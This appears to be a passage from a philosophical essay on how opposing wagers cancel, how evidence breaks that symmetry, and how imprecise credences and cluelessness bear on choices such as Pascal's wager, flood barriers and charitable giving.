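The remaining asymmetries matter only if enough is at stake. Suppose one chair is more likely than the other, by one in a million, to cause a loss of 1,000 units. Avoiding that chair is worth a thousandth of a unit, which is less than the trouble of thinking about it, so it makes sense to just sit down. But when the stakes are vast, a difference this small can still matter, so approximate symmetry is not enough to cancel a wager.

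### Swapping the acts

Norton's strictest standard of symmetry requires two descriptions to differ only in their labels, so that exchanging the labels turns each into the other. When we compare a wager with its opposite, the labels are the two acts. This suggests that we can test for symmetry by swapping the acts and checking whether each description becomes the other.

To apply the test, we write down the story on which the wager depends, including the steps from the act to the outcome. We then swap the two acts throughout, change nothing else, and check whether any evidence makes one version more probable than the other. If none does, the versions deserve equal credence. The stakes are also equal because both versions end in the same outcome, so the two cancel exactly.

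| Original story | Story with the acts swapped | Evidence that favours one version |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the old lady delays strangers, and their descendant becomes a dictator | Walking past changes the strangers' timing, and their descendant becomes a dictator | None |
| The old lady's grandchildren hear that a stranger helped her and become kinder | They hear that a stranger walked past and become kinder | Children tend to copy what they hear praised |
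| A flood barrier keeps the river out of a town | Having no barrier keeps the river out | Water flows downhill unless something stops it |

A critic can easily misuse the principle, as the flood barrier example shows. The mirror hypothesis described earlier was that heavy rain would collect behind the barrier and flood the town. The damage comes about differently than in the original story, so this hypothesis is not that story with the acts swapped. We therefore can't use symmetry to judge its probability, and the town has to look at its rainfall records.

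Religious counter-wagers can fail the test even when the swap is easy. Swapping belief and unbelief turns Pascal's God into one who saves sceptics, but scripture and the testimony of believers do not treat belief and unbelief alike. A critic who thinks this evidence is worthless or outweighed by other evidence has to argue about the evidence rather than appeal to ignorance.

The result of the test also depends on which acts we swap. In Sanjay's example of the exploding country, swapping "left" and "right" leaves two equally probable stories, so there is no reason to prefer either foot. If we swap "stamp" and "stand still", the two stories are not equally probable, because Cassie's record of predictions suggests that the country will probably explode if everyone stands still.

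## Evidence that breaks the symmetry

If two opposed stories are not equally probable, we need to know how far apart they are. Bayes' theorem shows this most clearly when we write it in terms of *odds*, the ratio of one probability to another. Let A and B be two opposed hypotheses and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

P(A | E) is the probability of A once we know E, and P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true. The first ratio on the right, the *prior ratio*, compares how probable the hypotheses are before we have the evidence. The second, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. *Evidential asymmetry* means that our evidence favours one of the two hypotheses, so that the ratio on the left differs from 1.

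Suppose one god rewards a certain act, another punishes it just as heavily, and each has a one-in-a-million probability of existing. We then learn something that had a 60% chance of happening if the first god exists and a 20% chance if the second does. The prior ratio is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the first god is now three times as probable as the second.

The formula does not give either god's new probability, which also depends on how likely the evidence was if neither god exists. In the table, the stakes are 100 million units on each side.

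| Chance of the evidence if neither god exists | First god afterwards | Second god afterwards | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 in a million | 1 in a million | 200 |
| 60% | 1 in a million | 0.33 in a million | 67 |
| 100% | 0.6 in a million | 0.2 in a million | 40 |

The wager keeps two thirds of its expected benefit in every row. In the last row, the evidence makes both gods less credible, just as the mugger's offer made his magic powers less credible, but the evidence still breaks the tie between the gods.

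Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so a second discovery with a ratio of ⅓ would make the two gods equally probable again. Ten witnesses who all copied the same manuscript are not independent, so they count roughly as one.

### Tradition and testimony

Jeff Jordan thinks that defenders of Pascal's wager can ignore gods invented by philosophers. According to Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2012), Jordan argues that a religious hypothesis deserves weight only if it has "the backing of a living tradition", because generations of believers will then have examined it. Invented gods have had no such scrutiny, so Jordan thinks we can leave them out, just as we leave out the possibility that a tossed coin will hover in mid-air. He hopes this will save an "ecumenical" wager, which favours traditional theism over atheism without choosing a religion.

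Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, gives zero probability to a theology supported only by its logical possibility. He compares this to a woman's certainty that she had parents. Giving zero probability to something possible can expose a person to a set of bets that look fair but are sure to lose money overall. Jordan accepts this risk because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

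Assigning such a god zero probability creates a worse problem. In the odds formula, zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever make the god credible, even if he appeared in the sky and explained his terms. A very small probability would avoid this, but a large enough stake could then make the god matter to the decision again.

Jordan also argues that a wager can persuade people only about "live" hypotheses, which they could adopt without revising many of their other beliefs. He says Druid theology isn't live for most people. That is a reason to expect few converts to Druidism, but it has no bearing on whether the Druids were right. A hypothesis can lower the expected value of an act even if nobody adopts it.

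Paul Saka, Jordan's most persistent critic, attacks the appeal to tradition on epistemological and anthropological grounds in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001). In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *Pascal's Wager about God*, he finds it hard to tell Jordan's dismissal of "bizarre" religions from emotional prejudice. He also thinks it irrational to drop an unlikely option when the stakes are high enough. If a critic's god has a probability of one in a million and threatens a loss of a billion units, leaving that god out of the calculation omits an expected loss of 1,000 units.

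Even a strict limit to traditional religions would not rescue theism. Saka describes a form of atheistic Buddhism in which people attain nirvana by clearing their minds, and filling their minds with thoughts of God prevents it. On this view, which is not a philosopher's invention, believing in God is a handicap.

Pasternack, who wants to defend the wager, also rejects Jordan's argument, on the grounds that past thinkers may have been as intelligent as we are but knew less. For example, Newton's principle of inertia undermined Aquinas's argument from motion to a first mover, and for centuries people believed that demons caused disease. Like Saka, Pasternack adds that under Jordan's rule the first Christians should have rejected Christianity, because it had no tradition behind it yet.

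These criticisms show that tradition is a poor filter, but it can still be evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely a tradition would be to arise and survive if its god existed than if a rival did. A god who saves only Christians has a reason to make Christianity known, so the spread of Christianity favours his existence over that of a god who saves sceptics. But parents teach their religion to their children whether or not it is true, so a tradition's survival may be only slightly better evidence than its beginning. And a god who wanted to test people's scepticism might allow false scriptures to spread.

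### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger try to change the prior ratio instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument. When many theories fit the same data, scientists choose the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think the simplest god is an "absolutely perfect" one, because perfection implies all of God's other traditional attributes. A hypothesis about a rival god needs further details about what he is like, which make it more complicated.

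How much this matters depends on how quickly probability falls with complexity. Under Solomonoff induction, a god whose description needs ten more binary digits than another's has a prior probability 1,024 times lower. Most of Cargile's gods, each devoted to contemplating a particular real number, would start out very improbable, since most real numbers take infinitely many digits to specify.

Saka argues that the appeal to simplicity fails for reasons similar to those he gives against tradition. Bradley Armour-Garb (1999), in *Betting on God*, agrees that the strategy fails but thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka raises a related objection to Schlesinger's use of the *principle of sufficient reason*, the claim that everything has an explanation. He argues that people who accept a version strong enough to support God are probably theists already and don't need the wager,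 while those who reject it will find theism no more probable than atheistic Buddhism.

An appeal to simplicity may rule out a god who cares about real numbers, but it does little to rule out the most important rival, a god who favours sceptics. Even if God is perfect, it does not obviously follow that he saves only believers, and "he saves those who believe" is no simpler than "he saves those who follow the evidence".

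### Hypotheses that a wager cannot include

Pasternack looks for help inside the wager. He wants to exclude rival gods without estimating their probabilities and without assuming anything that an atheist would deny. Someone who uses a decision table, he argues, has already accepted certain constraints on what can go in it:

- **Stability.** The same choice must lead to the same result for everyone who makes it. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one follower and refuse another on a whim, so nobody can fill in his column.
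- **Different outcomes.** A god who saves everyone, or damns everyone, gives no reason to choose one act over another.
- **Trust in one's own reasoning.** Descartes imagined an evil deceiver who distorts our thoughts. A person who wagered on such a being would have to doubt the arithmetic that recommended the wager.
- **A just universe.** Immanuel Kant held that practical reasoning presupposes a world where happiness matches moral worth. A god who saves people for wearing purple slippers indoors violates this presupposition.

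The slippers example falls under two constraints. If wearing slippers is the most important thing in life, we are so badly wrong about value that we cannot trust ourselves to compare rewards. If it is as trivial as it seems, the god is unjust and Kant's argument rules him out. Pasternack admits that this last step works only if Kant, or someone with a similar view, is right about practical reason. He also admits that the constraints do not narrow the options to one religion. He thinks they shift the burden to critics, who must check each god they invent against the constraints.

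The constraint about different outcomes is sound. Chen and Rubio's Athena, who saves everybody, dropped out of their comparison for the same reason. The stability constraint excludes less than it seems to, because we can calculate the expected value of following an erratic god if we have some idea of the odds. For example, a Loki who saves 70% of his followers and 40% of everyone else would be a good bet.

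The other two constraints share a more serious weakness. They give reasons against *choosing* a strange god, so they limit only the acts listed in the rows of the decision table. A counter-wager works as long as the god is among the possibilities listed in the columns. I might find it absurd to serve an evil deceiver and still give some credence to his punishing Christians, and that credence lowers the expected value of being a Christian. The constraints don't even rule out choosing the sceptic-favouring god, who is consistent, treats people differently according to their choices, leaves their reasoning alone and rewards something many people value.

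### Scripture against morality

Duncan accepts that scripture gives the Christian-favouring god an advantage. The New Testament claims to report what God has done, and no scripture supports the sceptic-favouring god. But Duncan thinks this testimony is extremely weak. The gospels contradict one another in places, and people who had not witnessed the events wrote them down decades later. Other religions also have their own scriptures and miracles. Still, with salvation at stake, even extremely weak evidence would be enough to decide how to act if nothing opposed it.

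Duncan offers a moral argument as a counterweight. Both gods deny people an incomparable good because of what they honestly believe, and he thinks a perfect being would not do that. The philosopher Philip Quinn had answered an earlier version of this complaint by arguing that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so those who don't receive it suffer no injustice. Duncan responds with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to the whole class except one child, whose red hair she dislikes. None of the children had earned any sweets, but the teacher still wrongs that child.

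If Duncan is right, a perfect god who saves only one group may be a contradiction. Because he could be mistaken about the argument, he gives each such god a probability above zero, but at most a small fraction of 1%. A mathematician may likewise be unsure of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although it is either necessarily true or necessarily false.

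The moral objection is weaker against the sceptic-favouring god. Pascal's wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. If they withhold belief, they are following the evidence, which is an intellectual virtue; if they believe, they are going beyond it. Duncan finds it less preposterous that a perfect god who withheld proof of his existence would reward people who respected the lack of proof than that he would reward people who believed anyway.

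He then has scripture on one side and morality on the other. If scripture supported the Christian-favouring god by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and morality counted against that god by the same ratio, the two would cancel. If scripture's ratio were 1.6, the odds would shift about 7% in that god's favour, which would be decisive with salvation at stake. Duncan does not think anybody can judge the evidence finely enough to tell which god is more probable. He concludes that the comparison is indeterminate, so the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief.

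He argues for this verdict partly on the grounds that both probabilities are tiny, so any difference between them must be even smaller. This gives the verdict little support, because we can still know how two tiny probabilities compare. For example, someone with two tickets in a lottery of 10 million is twice as likely to win as someone with one. The conflict between the two kinds of evidence is a much better reason for doubt.

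The two are also connected, because the weaker the evidence for Christianity, the more unfair it would be for God to insist on Christian belief. Duncan suggests that so many Christian thinkers saw no injustice in the doctrine because they thought the evidence was strong. Someone who finds the New Testament stronger evidence than Duncan does should therefore revise both sides of the comparison.

Defenders of Pascal might appeal to an imperfect god instead, since a moral objection is no evidence against a being who isn't moral. Duncan replies that Christian scripture is no evidence for such a being either. The imperfect gods on each side are then equally probable, which restores the symmetry.

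### Mechanisms, records and feedback

Evidence about this world is usually easier to assess. The town considering a flood barrier knows a *causal mechanism*, a series of steps by which the act would produce the result. River water can't pass through a solid wall, so a wall that is high enough keeps it out.

However, a mechanism can support either side. A wall also traps the rain that falls behind it, so the town must take the mirror hypothesis seriously. Each step in a mechanism also needs its own support, because a chain of five steps with an 80% chance each works only about a third of the time.

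The town can also look at what happened elsewhere. Suppose it is unsure whether barriers of this type reduce flood damage three times out of four or only once in four, and gives the two possibilities equal credence. Each barrier that helped is three times as likely on the first hypothesis, and each one that did harm is three times as likely on the second. If three barriers helped and one did harm, the likelihood ratio is

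3³ × ⅓ = 9.

With ten successes and four failures, it is 3⁶, or 729. So a record can break a tie quickly if the earlier cases are similar enough and the town has heard about the failures as well as the successes.

Feedback helps when it arrives before the stakes fall due. Take the case where a river flood and a rain flood are equally likely, at 10% each, and each puts $100 million at stake. A $2 million barrier then has an expected value of −$2 million. For another $1 million, the town could add gates and open them when water began to collect behind the wall, which would cut the loss from a rain flood to $20 million. The expected value becomes

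10 − 2 − 3 = $5 million.

The two floods are as likely as before, but the gates have made the stakes unequal because the town can now correct one of its mistakes in time.

Pascal's wager offers none of this. Nobody has observed how anyone fared in the afterlife, and if people ever learn which god exists, they learn it too late to change their bets. AI safety measures fall in between, since researchers can try some of them on existing systems but not on the more capable systems they worry about most.

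### Asymmetries that are not evidence

One hypothesis can feel much more probable than its opposite even when the evidence favours neither. To check this with the odds formula, we can ask whether we would have been just as likely to have the same experience if the opposite hypothesis were true. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the experience should not change the odds.

*Salience* often fails this check. A hypothesis is salient when it readily comes to mind, as the mugger's promised reward does once he has mentioned it. Sometimes it comes to mind for a good reason, as when people in a river town think about floods because they have seen them. But if a hypothesis comes to mind only because a famous philosopher wrote about it, we would have thought of it just as readily had it been false.

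*Vivid* details can make a story more convincing, but they also make it less probable. "The river will flood" must be at least as likely as "the river will flood at night, after a storm bursts the old dam". If a story has five independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the full story is 32 times less probable than its outline. A detailed hell may frighten people more than a vague one, but the details count in its favour only if there is evidence for them.

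The third mistake is to search for evidence on only one side. If the town pays an engineer to list the barrier's benefits, it may receive 20 benefits and no dangers. A dangerous barrier would have produced much the same list, so the list's length is almost worthless as evidence. A critic who looks only for mirrors makes the same mistake. Searching equally on both sides is more informative, though the town still has to weigh the findings rather than count them.

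Pascal's advice can create an asymmetry of this kind. He told doubters to live as believers do until belief came, and Saka lists some modern methods, including reading one-sided literature and joining a highly religious community. Someone who does this may come to find Christianity very probable. But the same methods would probably have worked for Islam. The new confidence is therefore not evidence for either religion, so a person should compare the gods before starting to use these methods.

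### Good twins and evil twins

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) presents an argument where the symmetry concerns people instead of gods. In its opening case, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds either ten doses or none. You may take both boxes or only box B. A reliable predictor has already filled box B if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

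According to *causal decision theory*, the right act is the one that will cause the best results. You should therefore take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in box B and you will gain an extra dose. The right act by *evidential decision theory* is the one that is the best evidence of a good result, which here means taking only box B, since people who do so usually find ten doses.

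The universe is probably so large that many people very much like you face similar choices. If you take one box, that is evidence that they do too and find their boxes full. This multiplies the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal theory, because you have no effect on those people. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually follow the evidential one, even if the causal one seems considerably more probable. Their argument assumes that one should *hedge*, giving extra weight to the theory with more at stake. They consider this assumption plausible but unproven, partly because a person could also be uncertain about how to hedge, then about how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end.

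They also describe a version with an "evil twin". Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, box B holds $20,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Your evil twin always chooses as you do, but he gives his money to an "anti-charity", where each dollar cancels the good done by one of yours. His boxes contain half as much. On the causal theory, taking both boxes is still better by $10,000. On the evidential theory, the twin cuts the advantage of taking one box from $9,600 to $4,800.

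MacAskill and colleagues use this case to show that their way of comparing the theories does not always favour the evidential one. The case also shows how a counter-wager would work. If the twins' boxes are the same size as yours, each good twin adds $9,600 to the evidential case for taking one box and each evil twin subtracts the same amount.

| People who choose as you do | Evidential advantage of taking one box |
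|---|---|
| You alone | $9,600 |
| You and one evil twin | $0 |
| You and two evil twins | −$9,600 |
| 1,000 people with your values, including you, and 990 evil twins | $96,000 |

In the last row, someone with only 10% credence in the evidential theory should take one box if they hedge by expected value, because 10% of $96,000 is slightly more than 90% of $10,000. If evil twins were in the majority, the evidential theory would itself recommend taking both boxes. People who share your values but reliably make the opposite choice would also count against taking one box.

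The wager therefore depends on which group is larger. In a huge population the two groups will almost certainly differ in size. But if you have no idea which is larger, the other people cancel out in expectation, however large the actual difference is, and only your own $9,600 is left. Greaves's example of the old lady illustrates the same distinction between expected and actual effects.

Some evidence suggests that good twins are more common than evil ones. You are one example of a person who combines your values with your way of making decisions, and similar upbringings or evolutionary pressures might produce both together in other people. But values and reasoning ability may vary independently, in which case the link between them would be weak. Even a weak link could be enough. If 50.001% of a billion people who choose as you do were good twins and the rest were evil, there would be 20,000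 more good twins than evil ones.

### How strong the evidence must be

We can now rearrange the cancellation condition to find the odds that a wager requires. As before, p and V are the wager's probability and stake, q and W are those of its mirror, and c is the cost of acting. The condition pV − qW > c becomes

p / q > (W / V) × 1 / (1 − c / pV),

provided that c is smaller than pV. If it is not, the act isn't worth its cost even without a mirror. The fraction c/pV is the cost as a share of the wager's expected gain. With equal stakes, the required odds are:

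| Cost as a share of expected gain | Wager must be more probable than its mirror by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 1% | 1.01 |
| One in a million | 1.000001 |

The basic flood barrier is in the 20% row, so a river flood must be at least 1.25 times as likely as a rain flood. If the mirror's stake is twice the wager's, all these factors double.

If p and c are fixed, weaker evidence is enough when the stakes are larger. In the last row, almost any evidence would be enough, but a person has to be right about which side the total evidence favors.

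This standard is hard to meet when the total depends on several rough judgements. Suppose someone multiplies five likelihood ratios and each estimate could be 20% too high. If all five are, the product is too high by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The true ratio could then be 0.8 when the estimated product is 2, which would favour the mirror. If the estimated product is 10, the true ratio would still be at least 4, enough for every row of the table except the first.

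## Opposing reasons that cannot be weighed

With estimates this rough, a person can have plenty of evidence about two opposed hypotheses and still be unable to tell which is more probable. Duncan thought this was true of scripture and morality, and the same problem arises in choices that have nothing to do with gods. Greaves calls it *complex cluelessness* and gives three conditions for it:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another.
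2. We have some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

The old lady's case was only simple cluelessness, because there was no such reason on either side.

### Bednets and population

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. When she was writing, charity evaluators consistently ranked it at or near the top. Their standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. Preventing one such death might give a child another 60 years of life.

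Saving a child also affects other people. The child adds one person to the population and may later have children, but parents who expect their children to survive may decide to have fewer. Studies differ on which effect is larger. If the population does grow, it is hard to say whether that is good. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites evidence that larger populations strain the natural world more and evidence that they produce more inventions. Greaves thinks that such effects combined may well be far larger than the benefit to the child.

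The principle of indifference does not apply to the arguments about population. In the old lady's case, swapping the acts gave an equally plausible story. Greaves sees no such symmetry between the argument that more people use up more resources and the argument that more people invent more things, since no swap turns one into the other. These arguments rest on different evidence, and either could be much stronger than the other.

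Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive. A principle that did require it would lead to the same contradictions as in the example of the books' colours.

### A set of probability functions

One way to represent this kind of uncertainty is to replace a person's single credence with *imprecise credences*, a set of probability functions that each assign a probability to every claim the person is considering. When the evidence does not favour one function over certain others, the set includes them all.

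Mogensen discusses an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every function in the set gives red a probability of ⅓, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to ⅔. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single function makes both preferences maximise expected value, because the first requires black to have a probability below ⅓ and the second requires the same of yellow, but the two probabilities must add up to ⅔.

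For the urn, an advocate of indifference can reply that nothing distinguishes black from yellow, so each should get ⅓. That reply is not available to the town with the flood barrier if its evidence is of two different kinds. Suppose that old chronicles suggest the river is the greater danger, while new climate models suggest that heavy rain is. The town can build a simple earth bank for $100,000. As before, it would save $100 million in a river flood and add $100 million of damage in a rain flood. The town's set includes these three functions and others between them:

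| River flood | Rain flood | Gap (percentage points) | Net leverage | After cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | −1 | −$1 million | −$1.1 million |
| 10% | 9.5% | +0.5 | +$0.5 million | +$0.4 million |
| 11% | 9% | +2 | +$2 million | +$1.9 million |

Building has the higher expected value if the gap is more than 0.1 points. The town should build according to some functions in its set and should not according to others.

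Averaging the functions would require deciding how much weight each one deserves. As *A note against the maximality rule* points out, a person with imprecise credences need not assign probabilities to the functions in the set, and doing so would produce a precise credence again. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes imprecision from merely distrusting exact numbers or expecting to change one's mind. In his view, the key feature of imprecision is suspended judgement.

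### Three rules of permissibility

The instruction to maximise expected value does not tell the town what to do, because each act has a range of expected values. Greaves considers three ways to extend it:

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on the earth bank |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other act has a higher expected value on every function | The town may build or not build |
| Restrictive | No other act has a higher expected value on any function | Both choices are wrong |
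| Supervaluational | Definitely, if it is best on every function; definitely not, if every function ranks some other act higher; otherwise this is indeterminate | It is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible |

Greaves wants to explain the deep discomfort that some people feel in these situations. She thinks the liberal rule fails to explain it because the rule makes the choice too much like that of Buridan's ass, where the sensible response is to pick a pile of hay at random and feel no unease.

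The restrictive rule creates an odd moral dilemma, because neither act has to involve anything abhorrent, such as killing or cruelty. If we can say only that every option is wrong, picking at random again seems acceptable.

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising. Each function permits only one of the two acts, unless they tie. The town may therefore know that one of its choices is wrong even though there is no fact about which. She offers this as a preliminary suggestion and is not sure that the discomfort is rational.

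### The sweetener test

When a wager and its mirror cancel exactly, the act has no net leverage, so the smallest extra cost or benefit determines whether to act. Philosophers call such an extra a *sweetener*. Suppose the government offers the town a grant if it builds the bank. The table compares an exact tie with the town's actual range, in millions of dollars.

| | Gap of exactly zero | Gap from −1 to +2 points |
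|---|---|---|
| The town pays the full cost | −0.1: do not build | −1.1 to +1.9: unsettled |
| Grant of $150,000 | +0.05: build | −0.95 to +2.05: unsettled |
| Grant of $1.2 million | +1.1: build | +0.1 to +3.1: build |

A grant slightly larger than the cost breaks the tie, but it does not settle the choice when the gap is imprecise. The town would rather build with the grant than without it. But it has no preference between leaving the bank unbuilt and building it, whether with or without the grant. If "no preference" meant that the options were equally good, building with the grant would be as good as building without it, which is false.

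If critics of a wager can show that the opposing reasons cancel exactly, the cost alone is a reason not to act, but if they can show only that the reasons cannot be weighed, they have no grounds for calling the act a waste of effort. Raising the stakes doesn't help the wager's defenders either. If both stakes were ten times as large, net leverage would range from −$10 million to +$20 million, and its sign would be just as unclear.

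The philosopher Caspar Hare has an example where a sweetener does decide between options that are hard to compare. An Alpine holiday and a beach holiday appeal to you in such different ways that adding $20 to one would not settle which is better. The tickets for the two holidays are in separate closed bags. You don't know which ticket is in which bag, but one bag also contains $20. Hare says you should take the bag with the money, even though you know you would have no preference if you could see the tickets.

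His verdict is convincing because your evidence about the bags is symmetric. Either bag might hold either ticket, so the only known difference between them is the $20. The town's chronicles and climate models are not symmetric in this way.

### A wish or a malaria net

Mogensen uses imprecise credences to challenge the judgement, which many donors regard as obvious, that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco, which cost the city about $105,000. The Against Malaria Foundation can buy and distribute a mosquito net for about $4.50, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for roughly $4,500.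 The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good should prefer the nets.

According to Mogensen, this conclusion holds only if all else is equal. Saving lives might affect population, economic growth and the pace of invention, each of which might slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. By one of Nick Bostrom's estimates, reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A tiny change in the risk could therefore outweigh the lives of all the children the nets save, and nobody knows whether the nets would raise or lower it.

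Mogensen thinks that a reasonable set of probability functions will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good. He combines this with the *maximality rule*, which is the same as Greaves's liberal rule: we should prefer one act to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. It follows that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

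The width of the set is the weakest part of the argument. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and relies on intuition. Roger White suggested that the set should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn where each coin biased towards its black side is matched by one equally biased towards its grey side. The coin might have almost any bias, yet your credence that it will land grey should be exactly ½.

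The maximality rule has problems of its own. It can permit an act that is not the best on any function. Suppose there are two functions and three acts:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 10 |
| Act C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B beats C on both functions, so maximality permits C. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 on each function.

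Adam Elga found another difficulty. Suppose your credence in rain ranges from 30% to 70%. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet reverses these payoffs. Each bet's expected value ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so maximality lets you decline them one after the other, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

Mogensen acknowledges both problems but finds no better alternative overall. One rival rule, which selects the act with the best worst case, would forbid the town to build the bank. He thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but cannot require it. He claims only that we cannot rule out maximality, and he is still inclined to believe Singer's conclusion. He also doubts that donors can avoid the problem by working directly on extinction risks, such as those from synthetic biology or AI, because there is little evidence that such work achieves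 its aims.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues for a broader conclusion than Mogensen's. He starts from *unawareness*, our failure to conceive of many of the futures that matter. A probability function needs a list of possibilities, and ours has gaps and many vague entries, such as "AI takes over". He therefore gives each strategy a range of expected values that allows for the missing possibilities.

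DiGiovanni argues that concern for the overall good never gives us a reason to prefer one act to another. To prefer an act because it does more good overall, we need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all its consequences, would give it a higher expected value. We have no such reason if our grasp of the consequences is too coarse, and DiGiovanni holds that our grasp of everything that might follow from an act, for everyone and for all time, is always too coarse.

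In a comment thread below Tremlett and Aldred (2026), *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown benefits and harms should cancel out in expectation. He argues that becoming aware of a new consequence should change our beliefs about those we have yet to discover, so the unknowns are not symmetric. For example, a town that learns its barrier would trap rain has some reason to suspect other hidden harms. If all such discoveries pointed the same way, the town could adjust its estimate. DiGiovanni's argument therefore requires that they point in different directions and that we cannot tell which way they point overall.

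### Setting aside what we cannot assess

Some people who accept much of this argument still think we have a reason to hand out bednets. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues try to justify that intuition by *bracketing*, or setting aside, the consequences about which we are clueless. They propose two versions of bracketing.

*Bottom-up* bracketing considers people one at a time. It sets aside everyone for whom we cannot say which act is better, then adds up the effects on the rest. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, we can say which act is better.

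Suppose an act affects three people, and the probability of state 1 is anywhere from 20% to 80%.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | +10 | −5 | −2 to +7 |
| Cal | −5 | +10 | −2 to +7 |
| Total | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Bob and Cal aside and reject the act because it harms Ann, even though it produces a better total in both states. Under top-down bracketing, we consider all three people together and favor the act. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, still defends the bottom-up version as more faithful to individual people.

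Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that one can apply bracketing to a series of choices without going round the circle and ending up worse off.

They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. For the same reason, bracketing gives little support to a wager whose main benefit is among the effects we cannot assess. Once we set aside that benefit and the mirror-image harm, we are left mostly with what we give up by acting and the act's more predictable effects.

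### Making a best guess

The most direct reply is that a rational person has precise credences, even on difficult questions. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds this view. On this view, a person settles on a probability by whatever means are available, calculates the expected values and acts on them. If the town's best guess for the gap is 0.5 points, it should build the bank for an expected gain of $400,000. Elga's bets support this view, because anyone with a precise credence in rain would accept at least one of them.

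DiGiovanni objects that it is arbitrary to choose one number over many others that are equally well supported. A commenter on the competition announcement replied that all reasoning eventually reaches a point where it cannot be justified further, and that a credence needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. The town does not need to decide whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.6 points, since either figure favours building. But it does need to decide whether the gap is above or below 0.1, and its evidence does not settle this.

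Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, distinguishes how a person should arrive at a credence from which credence the evidence supports. DiGiovanni's objection may conflate the two. The evidence may support a precise credence even if nobody has a reliable method for finding it. Chappell is also more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

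A commenter answered by imagining "Anti-Richard", an opponent whose best guess is that a nuclear war would do good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful. The commenter saw no reason to trust Chappell's judgement over this opponent's. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle such a dispute, just as none can refute someone who expects the future to be unlike the past, so we have to examine the claims themselves. This is a fair defence of judgement in general, but it is less reassuring about wagers, where thoughtful people often disagree about which side is more probable.

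Chappell also offers the principle that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run, which could break the deadlock. If this is even slightly true, and nothing outweighs it, it favours bednets over wishes. A commenter saw it as just another consideration to weigh. In any case, it would give less support to a wager whose benefits are all remote, because such a wager has few visible effects from which to predict the rest.

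Other critics accept imprecise credences but reject maximality. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that a few extreme functions can determine the verdict, although there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible functions. If the smallest gap in the town's set were 0.15 points, maximality would require the town to prefer building. If it were 0.05, the rule would give no preference, even if every other function strongly favoured building. Vinding prefers degrees of justification, which avoid this sudden change but still depend on where the set ends.

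### Ordinary choices

Greaves's three conditions also apply to many familiar decisions. She lists going to war, raising taxes to pay for schools, choosing a degree or a job, having children and giving up caffeine. Each has good reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. If cluelessness should stop us from acting on uncertain effects in the far future, it seems it should also stop us from choosing a job.

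Greaves thinks that someone who froze at every such decision would have a problem close to a mental illness. Most people accept that they must sometimes choose a little arbitrarily. She concludes that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or her conditions do not fully explain why they worry.

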